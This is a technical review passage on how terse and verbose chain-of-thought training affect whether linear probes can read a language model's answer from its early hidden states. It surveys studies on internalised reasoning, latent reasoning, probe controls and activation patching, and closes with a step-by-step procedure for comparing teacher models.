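The verbose format also allows more sequential computation. Each layer builds on the one below, so a model with 32 layers, such as Llama3-8B, can carry out at most 32 layers of dependent computation before its first prediction, however long the prompt is. Writing out a reasoning step extends this chain, because the step's result goes back in at the first layer and all 32 layers can work on it. After 100 tokens of reasoning, the chain can be up to 3,200 layers long. A fixed phrase like "Oliver is a" does not extend it, because its words contain no intermediate result.

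Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved how much this can add. Their main theorem concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Let *T*(*n*) be any polynomial, and take a yes-or-no problem that circuits with O(*T*(*n*)) gates can solve for inputs of *n* tokens. Then a transformer with a constant number of layers, a constant number of bits of precision and O(log *n*) numbers per hidden state can solve the same problem after writing O(*T*(*n*)) tokens of reasoning. In the paper's notation,

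SIZE[*T*(*n*)] ⊆ CoT[*T*(*n*), log *n*, 1].

The proof uses one written token for each gate. The numbers that mark each position in the text also encode the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs. The attention mechanism, which lets a position read from earlier ones, fetches the two input values. The rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the transformer writes it as the next token. For example, to evaluate "Oliver is a knight or Ethan is a knave", the transformer would write the value of "not E" and then the value of "O or not E".

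Without written steps, the same kind of transformer is much weaker. It can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, even if its hidden states grow polynomially with *n* and it writes O(log *n*) tokens. AC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Such circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an even number of ones. That problem resembles the counting task where the answer became readable only after the last digit.

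The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, though they may differ for each input length, and it does not guarantee that training will find them. The limit on terse models also applies only as inputs grow without bound, so it does not rule out solving an eight-person island puzzle in one pass. Eight people have only 256 possible combinations of roles, which a wide, shallow network could check in parallel. The depth argument implies only that one-pass solutions become harder to build as puzzles grow.

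Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems that seem to require long chains of dependent steps. In one, the model had to track five objects through a series of shuffles. Without written steps, its accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing.

Written steps also provide more training labels, which alone could explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results at positions within the input, where the models could not read them back as text. This always helped compared with training on the answer alone. But on the three tasks thought to need serial computation, writing the steps helped even more, especially for shallow models, so the extra labels do not fully explain the improvement. The comparison does not isolate depth perfectly, because reading correct steps during training may also make the task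 easier to learn.

### When terse training does not produce the answer

A model with a strong incentive to compute the answer may still not learn how. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers with no written steps. Both this model and a 12-layer version solved fewer than 1% of the problems.

The loss on each digit shows that the model quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between, although they were by then the only remaining source of loss. The last digit of a product depends on only two input digits, while the middle ones depend on many. Bai and colleagues conclude that training settled into a solution that did not combine enough of the input. A larger model did not help, but this seems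 specific to their set-up, since they also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95%.

A model can also lower the terse loss by memorising the training examples. Xie and colleagues measured this for the island puzzles with a score,

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model can still solve after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of them survive the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. Scores on the eight-person training puzzles were about that high. A model that has memorised its puzzles could give the right answers in training and still have nothing for a probe to find on a new puzzle.

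Memorisation is not specific to the terse format. The terse versions of GPT-4o-mini did not have consistently higher memorisation scores than the verbose ones. Terse training on puzzles of one size also generally improved accuracy on other sizes, which memorised answers could not do. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. The incentive to reach an answer early evidently does lead the model, at least partly, to learn a general method.

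### How a truth direction can form

A model can compute the answer without storing it where a linear probe can find it. The toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how predicting later text can produce a direction in the activations that encodes the answer.

Each training sequence contains two simple claims, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. With probability *ρ*, both are correct; otherwise, both are random. A model that has seen a wrong capital should therefore be less confident about the nationality.

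The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose there are *A* possible attributes, with *A* large. A model that knows all the facts but does not track whether the sequence is true has an average loss on the second attribute of

−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log((1 − *ρ*)/*A*).

If the model tracks whether a sequence is true, it predicts the true attributes perfectly and has a loss of log *A* on the random ones, so its average loss is (1 − *ρ*) log *A*. This is lower than the loss without tracking by the entropy of the true-or-false label. That entropy is the counterpart of *B* for a truth label, and it is only about 0.08 bits when 99% of the sequences are true.

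Even 0.08 bits was enough for a one-layer transformer trained with *ρ* = 0.99 to form a truth direction. The model learned the correct facts within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The model forms this direction by comparing a stated fact, such as a capital, with the one it has stored. When the two match, their contributions largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector than when they disagree. A normalisation step then rescales the vectors, which turns this difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. The same step makes the model more confident after a true statement.

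When Ravfogel and colleagues trained this model only on true sequences, so that tracking truth had no direct benefit, no truth direction appeared. A simpler version with fixed attention did develop one under the same condition, so a truth direction can form without a direct benefit.

Real text offers a similar but weaker incentive. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. Llama3-8B seems to use this regularity. In a factual statement, it gave the correct word a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

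None of these experiments involved written reasoning, and "true" in them means consistent with a memorised fact, so applying the result to a verbose teacher is an inference. If a truth direction forms because it helps predict later text, training should put less pressure on a model to form one at the last prompt token when written steps will make that text predictable anyway. For "Ethan is a knight", an early truth value could lower the terse model's prediction loss by a full bit, but it would lower the verbose model's loss by almost nothing if the steps before the answer already establish Ethan's role.

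The direction might also form later. Once a verbose model has written "This contradicts the assumption," encoding that the assumption was false would help it produce the next sentences, which depend on that information. Later formation would fit the late rise in probe scores, but it would not show that the model had lost an earlier representation.

### Taking the written steps away

If written steps reduce the need for internal computation, removing them should restore it. An older method does almost exactly this. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model trained to write its reasoning and then shortened the reasoning from the beginning, a few tokens at a time. With *m* reasoning tokens, of which the first *s* are gone, the loss becomes

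−log *p*(*y*, *c*ₛ₊₁ … *c*ₘ | *x*).

By the end, *s* = *m*, and the loss is the same as in terse training. For example, to multiply 12 × 34, the model first writes the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408, with the digits of each number in reverse order. The first deletion removes the 8 of 48. The model now has to produce the 4 directly from the question, so it must compute the missing step internally.

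The table shows how often GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, found the exact product.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The last two rows use the same architecture, which eventually does the same task without written steps. This network can therefore compute each digit in one pass, but ordinary terse training does not produce this method. The model still writes the product one digit at a time, so it can use earlier digits when it predicts later ones.

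Internalisation worked less well on word problems. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B solved 68% with written steps, 38% with answer-only training and 51% after training that gradually removed the steps. For Phi-3 3.8B, the figures were 74%, 28% and 31%, so gradual removal was hardly better than answer-only training.

Deng and colleagues report that the loss rose significantly whenever they removed more reasoning tokens during training, even if the model had fitted the previous stage perfectly. Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 led to worse results on seven-digit multiplication. The transition would probably have been easier if the model had already been computing the missing steps internally in a usable form. The rise in loss is only indirect evidence, since the model also had to get used to skipping text it had learned to write, and Deng and colleagues measured accuracy but did not probe the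 hidden states.

#### Inside the internalised model

Bai and colleagues used the same method to train a two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication, and it solved every problem. They then compared its internals with those of the terse model that had failed.

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, as *a*₀, *a*₁ … and *b*₀, *b*₁ …. To find digit *k* of the product, the model needs the running value

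*v*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from digit *k* − 1.

The last digit of *v*ₖ is the digit to write, and the remaining digits are the next carry. For 12 × 34, *v*₀ = 2 × 4 = 8. Then *v*₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1, and *v*₂ = 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. The product is 408.

Linear probes predicted *v*ₖ much more accurately from the internalised model than from the terse one. The internalised model multiplies pairs of digits in its first layer and stores the products in hidden states at many positions, including the digits of the second factor in the prompt. When it writes a digit of the answer, its second layer retrieves the products it needs. Probing only the last prompt token would miss most of this computation.

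The researchers then trained the model to multiply perfectly without any reasoning text by adding a loss that rewarded it for making *v*ₖ readable by a linear probe. Dingeto's auxiliary heads similarly rewarded readable words. The answer loss already favored computing *v*ₖ, but on its own its signal was too weak for the model to learn how.

These results support half of the mechanism quite well. A model can learn to compute steps internally when the written steps are gradually removed. Testing the other half would require probing the model before any written steps were removed, but Bai and colleagues compared the internalised model only with the terse one.

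### Intermediate values in latent reasoning

Latent-reasoning models are a second way to remove the text. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied small transformers trained with CODI, the method that Ferreira and colleagues had compared with terse and verbose versions of a larger model. The task is to update a number repeatedly. It starts as *s*₁ = *x*₁, and each step computes

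*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, *s*₂ is the remainder of 55, which is 5, and the answer *s*₃ is 21.

In this two-step version, the intermediate value *s*₂ was readable at the marker between the prompt and the latent states, and linear probes could still read it with near certainty in all six latent states. The model used the value at the marker. Liang and Pan took pairs of problems with the same last input but different values of *s*₂, and copied the hidden state at the marker from one problem into the other. In 90.1% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the problem the hidden state came from. The same swap at the fifth latent state had this effect in only 0.5% of cases, although a probe could still read *s*₂ there.

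A model that cannot write down *s*₂ can compute it almost as soon as it has read the inputs. On three-step problems, both intermediate values usually appeared, one after the other. But on problems with four or more steps, probes could reliably read only the last one or two values.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the earlier inputs still affect the answer. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the previous value is lost. The model then often needs only a rough summary of the early inputs. If the divisor is a prime such as 41, no multiplication loses information. In that case, the latent model solved only 9% of problems with up to 32 inputs, and the last intermediate value was no longer readable. A model that wrote its steps solved all of them, and a terse one solved 5%. Removing the written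 steps means the model needs to compute internally, but it must also have enough capacity to do so.

Terse training alone sometimes produced the intermediate values too. In a three-layer terse model, each value became readable at the next input in the prompt, but in a five-layer version the values were hardly readable at all. Details that have little to do with the task can evidently affect whether answer-only training leads to readable steps.

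#### Limiting computation on easy words

The opposite approach is to restrict internal computation so that a model has to write more. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes letting a model stop at an early layer when the next token is easy to predict. An ordinary model can use the remaining layers at that point to prepare for later tokens. A model that stops early would have less opportunity to do this.

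Their plan has two stages. The model first learns to recognise the layer at which it can stop without changing its output. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for stopping even earlier while still solving the task. They have reported results only for the first stage, on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. At their standard setting, the model stopped early on 47% of tokens but skipped only 6.4% of the layers, and an automated judge's score for coherence fell from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. They have not tested whether the method moves any reasoning into the text.

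### When knowing the answer helps predict the reasoning

The proposal rests on an observation that is also the best objection to the mechanism. Karthik and colleagues, who rely on earlier research for this point, note that a model's hidden states often contain information about words it will write several tokens later. Training has no rule that each position should prepare only the next word. If *h*₀ is the hidden state at the last prompt token and ℓᵢ is the loss on the *i*-th token after it, the training signal that reaches *h*₀ is

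∂L/∂*h*₀ = Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂*h*₀,

because every later position can read *h*₀ through attention. An early answer is therefore useful whenever it makes any later part of the reasoning easier to predict.

Computing the answer early would help a great deal with some reasoning text. In the puzzle where Oliver is a knave, an early answer does not help because the program's text begins with the wrong assumption. But a person might solve the puzzle first and then write an explanation without the dead end, beginning "Assume Oliver is a knave." A model trained on that text has to know Oliver's role by the fourth word, just as a terse model does. If it doesn't, its loss is again a full bit higher, but in the reasoning instead of the answer. Verbose training on explanations like this would then reward an early answer as much as terse training, and possibly more if later sentences also depend on it.

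Training on written reasoning can also teach the model the internal method. CODI trains the same weights to write out the reasoning and to answer after latent states. On problems with 31 steps, Liang and Pan found that the last intermediate value stayed readable when they removed the loss that matches hidden states between the two modes. When they also removed the loss on written reasoning, the value was no longer readable. Learning to write the steps had helped the model represent them when it was not writing. Li and colleagues' results with hints also support this, since intermediate labels improved accuracy even when the model could not read them back.

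This is good evidence that written steps can strengthen internal computation, but neither experiment trained a purely verbose model. Both also required the model to reach the answer without reading its own steps, which preserved the incentive to compute internally. A verbose teacher doesn't have to do this, so what it learns about the steps may stay in the part of the network that writes them.

The quality of the reasoning also matters. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on reasoning in which they had shuffled the steps or replaced one with a step from another puzzle. Accuracy on new puzzles still improved, but more slowly than with correct reasoning. If the written steps do not reliably lead to the answer, a model can lower the last term of the verbose loss by working from the puzzle itself. Faulty reasoning could therefore preserve an early answer that correct reasoning would make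 unnecessary, but nobody has probed these models to check.

### When each effect should dominate

Verbose training should produce a weaker early answer than terse training if the problem takes several dependent steps, the reasoning opens with words that do not depend on the answer, and each written step follows easily from the ones before it. The program-generated text for larger island puzzles comes close to meeting all three conditions. A terse model must also be able to learn the task, because otherwise it would have no early answer to compare with the verbose model's.

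The early answer should survive, or even become stronger, when the written reasoning states its conclusion in the first few words. It should also survive on recall questions, where probes did find early answers, because the model needs only a few layers to answer them and may do so whether or not this lowers the loss. Mixing terse examples into the verbose training data should also help preserve the early answer, as long as the prompt does not indicate which format to use.

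The argument so far covers what training rewards a model for learning. Removing an answer the model already computes is different, because the verbose loss doesn't penalise early answers. If the base model already encodes the answer at the last prompt token, verbose training removes some of the reward for keeping it there. The answer might then fade, as the words did in Dingeto's study, or persist for a long time, as the grammar did in Luo and colleagues' study. Untrained models rarely solve island puzzles with many inhabitants in one pass, so verbose training probably has little to remove for those puzzles.

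## How to compare probe results from verbose and terse teachers

The scores in this example are invented. A researcher fine-tunes a terse and a verbose teacher from one base model to answer "true" or "false" to conclusions about island puzzles, such as "Ethan is a knight". New linear probes for the same label, tested on new puzzles, get these AUROCs:

| Teacher | Last prompt token | Pre-answer token |
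|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Verbose | 0.58 | 0.99 |

The terse teacher's two scores are equal because it writes nothing before its answer, so both columns refer to the same token.

At the last prompt token, the verbose teacher seems to hold far less truth information than the terse one. If the researcher probes each teacher just before it answers, the verbose teacher scores higher, but its activations at that point can draw on a finished solution.

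That solution might end with "Oliver is a knight. Ethan is a knight." To label the conclusion "Ethan is a knight", the model only has to compare it with a sentence it has just written, which almost any language model can do. The researcher can check this by giving the verbose teacher's text to the base model and training a probe on the base model's activations. If that probe also scores about 0.99, the result comes from the text rather than from the verbose training. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result when they gave one model's reasoning to another.

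The terse teacher's 0.93 is also less informative than it looks. A terse teacher answers "true" when its output layer scores that word above "false". Apart from a rescaling step, the output layer is linear, so

score("true") − score("false") = (*u*_true − *u*_false)·*h*,

where *h* is the rescaled last-layer state at the last prompt token and the *u*'s are the output weights for the two words. This is a linear probe that the terse training itself has fitted. If the teacher is right on 90% of new puzzles, a linear readout with 90% accuracy must exist in its last layer. The verbose teacher's output layer only has to predict an opening word such as "Assume" at that point, so its accuracy guarantees nothing about that state.

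A high terse score is therefore to be expected, which is another reason to compare the verbose teacher with the base model.

### The text contains more than the stated answer

Deleting every sentence that states the answer probably doesn't make the pre-answer comparison fair. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that most of the useful content survives such a deletion. They had one language model write reasoning for multiple-choice questions, altered the text, and gave it to a second model that had to choose the answer. They call the second model a probe, but it reads text, not hidden states. For one of their eight combinations of models, this was the accuracy on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions:

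| Text given with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Reasoning with all its words in random order | 69.6% |
| Reasoning in three-word blocks in random order | 78.3% |
| Reasoning with its sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Intact reasoning | 84.2% |

The scrambled words no longer formed an argument, but they still provided about 57% of the benefit of the intact text ((69.6 − 49.9)/(84.2 − 49.9)). Deleting the sentences that announced an answer, which made up 3% to 11% of the words, lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers cut more from the end of the text, so the useful content was spread throughout. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit.

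A hidden state at the pre-answer token can contain information from all of these words, so a probe might find the answer there even if the model never followed the deduction. The researcher needs a text-only baseline to measure how well the same text predicts the same label without the hidden states. A word-count classifier is a start, but it can miss patterns that a language model would detect, so it is best to use a language model as well.

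Island puzzles should be less vulnerable to scrambled words, because almost every sentence contains "knight" or "knave" and the words alone do not show who is which. But nobody has tested this, and other cues could remain after scrambling, such as how often the program withdraws an assumption.

### Format

A probe can also succeed by recognising how a question is presented. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to identify the type of reasoning that a question is meant to require. They ran Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three datasets, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the type from the last prompt token with 100% accuracy.

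The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted each hidden state from the dataset it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted these predictions and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The experiment's design made this large fall inevitable. Each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing the average difference between datasets also removed the average difference between types. When all classes have the same average, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss can do no better than make the same prediction for every hidden state. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation, but they show only that this design cannot distinguish format from reasoning type, which is still a good reason to distrust the 100%.

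A comparison of teachers has the same problem if their prompts differ. If the verbose teacher's prompt includes "think step by step" and the terse teacher's includes "answer only", their states at the last prompt token will differ regardless of training. Both teachers should therefore get the same prompt. Each puzzle should also appear with both a true and a false conclusion, so that a probe can't predict the label from the names or the word "knight".

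*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample to the effect. It trained one linear probe to predict whether a mathematics problem is solvable, which it calls knowledge, and another to predict whether the model's response treats the problem as solvable, which it calls verbalization. In all three pairs of related models, the knowledge probe had a higher AUROC on the reasoning model than on its counterpart.

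| Pair | Instruction-following model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.655 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.872 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.824 | 0.851 |

Reasoning training did not make truth information harder to read from these models' hidden states at the tokens probed. But those 20 tokens were spread across the written output, which the reasoning models produced after a separate reasoning trace, so the results provide little evidence about the last prompt token. The two models in each pair also differ in more than the amount of reasoning in their training data.

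The absolute scores may also be inflated. The researchers pooled responses to several prompts, one of which explains why the problem cannot be solved and was used only with unsolvable problems. If that prompt accounted for a quarter of the unsolvable examples, a probe that recognised it and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, not far below the lowest score in the table. Any such inflation would affect both models in a pair, so it does not explain the differences between them.

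### Length and content

A verbose teacher can read the intermediate results it has written, and it also has more tokens over which to compute. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to separate these two benefits. They sampled many responses from 25 models and paired those that solved the same problem by the same plan, with one response at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

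After matching, the longer responses from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems, which is practically no difference. Matching was essential, since length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 in one Qwen3-4B model beforehand, presumably because models write more on problems that are hard for them. In reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled into smaller networks, longer responses were 1.9 points more accurate. The successful ones tended to contain more checking, while extra restatement made no difference.

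In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote solutions into concise and wordy versions with the same steps, hid the numbers, and asked a model to complete the answer. The wordy version typically helped by 1 to 4 points. Meaningless filler of the same length gave no such benefit on arithmetic problems.

Wang and Reid measured the accuracy of answers, not of probes, so their results apply to the teachers only by analogy. The results suggest that if a probe score rises during the reasoning, the content of the steps is a more likely cause than the number of tokens.

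Response length could still affect the probe score at the last prompt token. A researcher could test this with a third teacher, trained to write a row of dots as long as the verbose teacher's reasoning and then the answer. The dots contain no intermediate results, so this teacher has to work out the answer internally, but it can do so at any point before the answer. If its score at the last prompt token is as low as the verbose teacher's, delaying the answer is enough to lower the score. If its score stays high, the written steps probably contribute to the verbose teacher's low score.

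### Accuracy and the choice of questions

If one teacher has learned the puzzles and the other hasn't, a difference in their probe results may only reflect that gap. The teachers should therefore have similar accuracy on new puzzles. The easiest way to achieve this is to choose puzzle sizes that both can solve. Stopping the better teacher's training early would also match their accuracy, but it would give that teacher less time to change.

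The main comparison should use all the puzzles, and a second one can use only those that both teachers solved. Probing each teacher only on the puzzles it solved would give the teachers different test sets. The terse teacher will probably have solved fewer of the hard puzzles, so its probe would get an easier set and might score higher for that reason alone.

The researcher should also label the correct answer and the teacher's answer separately, since a probe may track one better than the other. When Xiros and colleagues hinted to Qwen3-4B-Instruct that a problem might be unsolvable, the verbalization probe's prediction changed while the knowledge probe's did not in 24.0% of cases, and the reverse happened in 10.2%. If a teacher is nearly always right, the two labels agree too often for a probe to distinguish them.

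### Control tasks for the probe

A nonlinear probe can find an answer stored like the XOR of two bits, but it may also work out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to deal with this problem. A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that follow some simple feature of the input. The difference

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

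shows how much better the probe does with the real labels. If the control score is high, the probe can learn arbitrary rules from these states, and its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain into another run of the same question will produce the right answer. Copies of early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far into the chain a state lies. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 on the real labels, 0.615 on the first control and 0.552 on the second, so they had evidently found more than position.

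For island puzzles, the control could give every conclusion a fixed random label, so that "Ethan is a knight" always counts as 1 and "Oliver is a knight" always as 0, whatever the puzzle says. A probe can learn these labels by recognising the sentence. Selectivity should be reported for each teacher, because the control labels may be easier to learn from one teacher's states than from the other's.

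### Information that is readable but may not be used

Even a well-controlled probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a written solution would reach a wrong answer. The label records whether the model's answer is correct, not what the correct answer is.

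On new mathematics problems, a probe at the end of Qwen2.5-3B's solution reached an AUROC of about 0.95. A probe at the end of the first reasoning step reached 0.787, while a word-based classifier that read the same step reached 0.590. The probe's first-step score comes from only 89 solutions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84. A language model might also have scored higher than the word-based classifier on the same text, so the real gap between text and hidden states could be smaller.

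The probe might have detected difficult problems rather than errors. To check this, the researchers sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. On the 18 problems where Qwen2.5-3B produced both kinds, the probe gave wrong solutions an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 14 problems could be compared, and right solutions scored slightly higher than wrong ones. Its probe may therefore have detected little besides difficulty.

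The researchers also tried to use the signal to improve the answers, mostly without success. Removing the error direction from the hidden states while the model wrote changed accuracy by between -6 and +4 points. Choosing the one of 12 solutions with the lowest error score gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Blending in states from correct solutions at half strength reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to zero.

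Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. That is plausible, but their interventions are imprecise. A state from another solution also carries information about different sentences, so inserting it can wreck the text whether or not the error signal matters. In the same set of tests, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which points toward a causal role. The reported percentages would fit a sample of 15 problems, in which case the gain is two more correct answers.

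A better test for the two teachers would change only the hidden state at the last prompt token, unlike the pushes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. The researcher would push that state along the probe's truth direction, let each teacher write freely, and count how many answers change.

The test also needs pushes of equal size in random directions. Sahoo and colleagues used 20 random directions and calculated

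*p* = (*k* + 1)/(20 + 1),

where *k* is the number of random directions that did at least as well as the chosen one. Their *p* of 0.286 corresponds to *k* = 5. The lowest possible value with 20 directions is 1/21, or 0.048, so a convincing result would need more.

A verbose teacher may also reread the puzzle as it writes and undo the change made to its activations. If its answers stay the same, they do not depend on the altered activations, but a probe may still have been able to read the truth value there.

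### Copying states out of a written chain

Two studies come closer to showing that hidden states contain useful information. They use activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B twice on each of 1,319 school math problems. In the first run, the model reasoned step by step, and the researchers saved the hidden states of every token it wrote. In the second run, the prompt asked for only the number. The researchers replaced the state at the last prompt token, at one layer, with one of the saved states and let the model continue.

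Without a patch, Llama answered 8.7% of the problems correctly in the second run, and Qwen answered 19.8%. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. For Llama, these included 205 of the 211 problems it had got wrong with written reasoning.

These percentages don't prove that the answer was there all along, because "at least one" is a very lenient standard. A chain of about 170 tokens, patched at 16 layers, gives roughly 2,700 attempts per problem. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.998²⁷⁰⁰, or 99.5%, of problems. The attempts are not independent, and the actual success rates were much higher, between 18% and 33% for Llama depending on the layer. Those rates are better evidence than the headline figure, as is a control in which the researchers replaced successful patches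 with random vectors of the same length and only 20.7% still worked.

Llama's outputs after patching suggest that the saved states often supply a way of continuing, and perhaps a plan, rather than a finished answer. Many successful patches seem to make the model start reasoning in text again, despite the instruction not to. When Llama wrote a full solution after a patch, its answer was right 62.5% of the time. When it gave only a number, its answer was right 10.8% of the time, little better than without a patch. States from the first quarter of the chain also worked more often than states from the last quarter (33.6% compared with 22.0%), although the later states come after more of the solution has been written.

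The later work on task-solving directions goes further. For each question in 25 tasks, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* averages the saved states whose patches succeeded, *c*⁺, and those whose patches failed, *c*⁻. It then rotates the state at the last token of the answer-only prompt to point along

*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5*c*⁻.

Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, with the models writing only about 19 tokens per question. With full written reasoning, Llama reached 69% and Qwen reached 77%.

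However, the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the states. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", any state that makes the model say "true" counts as a success. The resulting direction might mean little more than "say true", which would work even if the model didn't know the answer. Directions averaged over all the questions in a task can't pass on individual answers in this way, and they brought no improvement. A model trained to predict each direction from the answer-only prompt didn't help either.

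Changing a single hidden state can be enough to produce the right answer, but this does not show that the original state contained that answer. The patching results are also consistent with a low probe score in a verbose teacher, because the copied states come from the written chain and the low score is measured at the token before the chain.

### Training a student on a teacher's hidden states

The position of the hidden state has practical consequences when a researcher uses it to train a student. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, developed a method called Probe-KD. It trains a probe on the teacher's hidden states and then trains the student to match the probe's predictions. The student's loss is

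L = *α* KL(*p*_probe ‖ *p*_student) + (1 − *α*) CE(*y*, *p*_student).

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the probe's, the second is the usual cross-entropy loss on the correct answer *y*, and *α* is 0.7. The student never receives the hidden states themselves.

The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student was an 86-million-parameter text classifier. The main probe read all 28 layers at the last token (100,352 numbers) and had more than 50 million adjustable weights. A probe this large might learn part of the task itself. That would be a serious problem in a comparison of teachers, though Brown and Russell point out that it is not a problem if the aim is a better student.

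The table gives results for AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options.

| Measure | Original teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own accuracy | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| Student trained on the teacher's output probabilities | 26.6% | 27.8% |
| Student trained with Probe-KD | 29.4% | 28.7% |

Fine-tuning improved the teacher, but the Probe-KD student did slightly worse. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that fine-tuning moved some of the reasoning out of the hidden states and into text, even though one would expect the same result if it had.

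The paper does not say whether the fine-tuning data contained written reasoning, and it has no second teacher trained in the other format. It also gives no probe accuracy for the fine-tuned teacher, so we can't tell whether the answer became harder to read from the teacher's hidden states. The 0.7-point gap is small compared with other fluctuations in the same experiment. For example, a Probe-KD student's score fell from 27.8% to 25.9% when the training data doubled from 333 to 667 questions. A student trained on the correct answers alone reached 29.3%. Since the Probe-KD loss also includes the correct answers, the student's accuracy may reveal very little about the teacher's hidden states.

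The method can still help in choosing a teacher. With the invented scores, a probe on the verbose teacher's last prompt token would give the student poor labels, so the terse teacher would be the better source. A probe on the verbose teacher's pre-answer token would give excellent labels, but so would the answer the teacher writes one token later.

A probe can still be useful there if its confidence matches its accuracy more closely than the teacher's does. On AQuA-RAT, the original teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but its accuracy was only 44.7%. The probe's average confidence was 52%, close to its accuracy of 50.3%.

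Some methods train the student to imitate the teacher's hidden states directly. In the same study, a student trained this way scored 27.4% on AQuA-RAT and 38.6% on a set of difficult science questions. A student trained only on correct answers scored 52.3% on the science questions. Imitating a verbose teacher's pre-answer state could be even harder, because the teacher builds that state from a page of its own reasoning and the student would have to produce it from the question alone.

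### A procedure for the comparison

A researcher who wants to know whether verbose training has reduced the truth information in a model's early states could proceed as follows.

1. Fine-tune a terse and a verbose copy of one base model on the same puzzles, with the same prompt, learning rate and number of updates. A third copy that writes dots before its answer would help to separate length from content.
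2. Choose puzzle sizes on which the terse and verbose copies have similar accuracy. Test all the models on the same new puzzles, each with a true and a false conclusion, and never divide one puzzle between the probe's training and test sets.
3. Read the base model and every copy at the last prompt token. Read the copies that write text at several points in that text and at the pre-answer token too. Cover all layers, and choose the best one on separate validation puzzles, because picking the highest of 32 test scores would inflate the result.
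4. Train new probes for each model, position and layer. Also apply the base model's probes to the fine-tuned copies, which will reveal drift.
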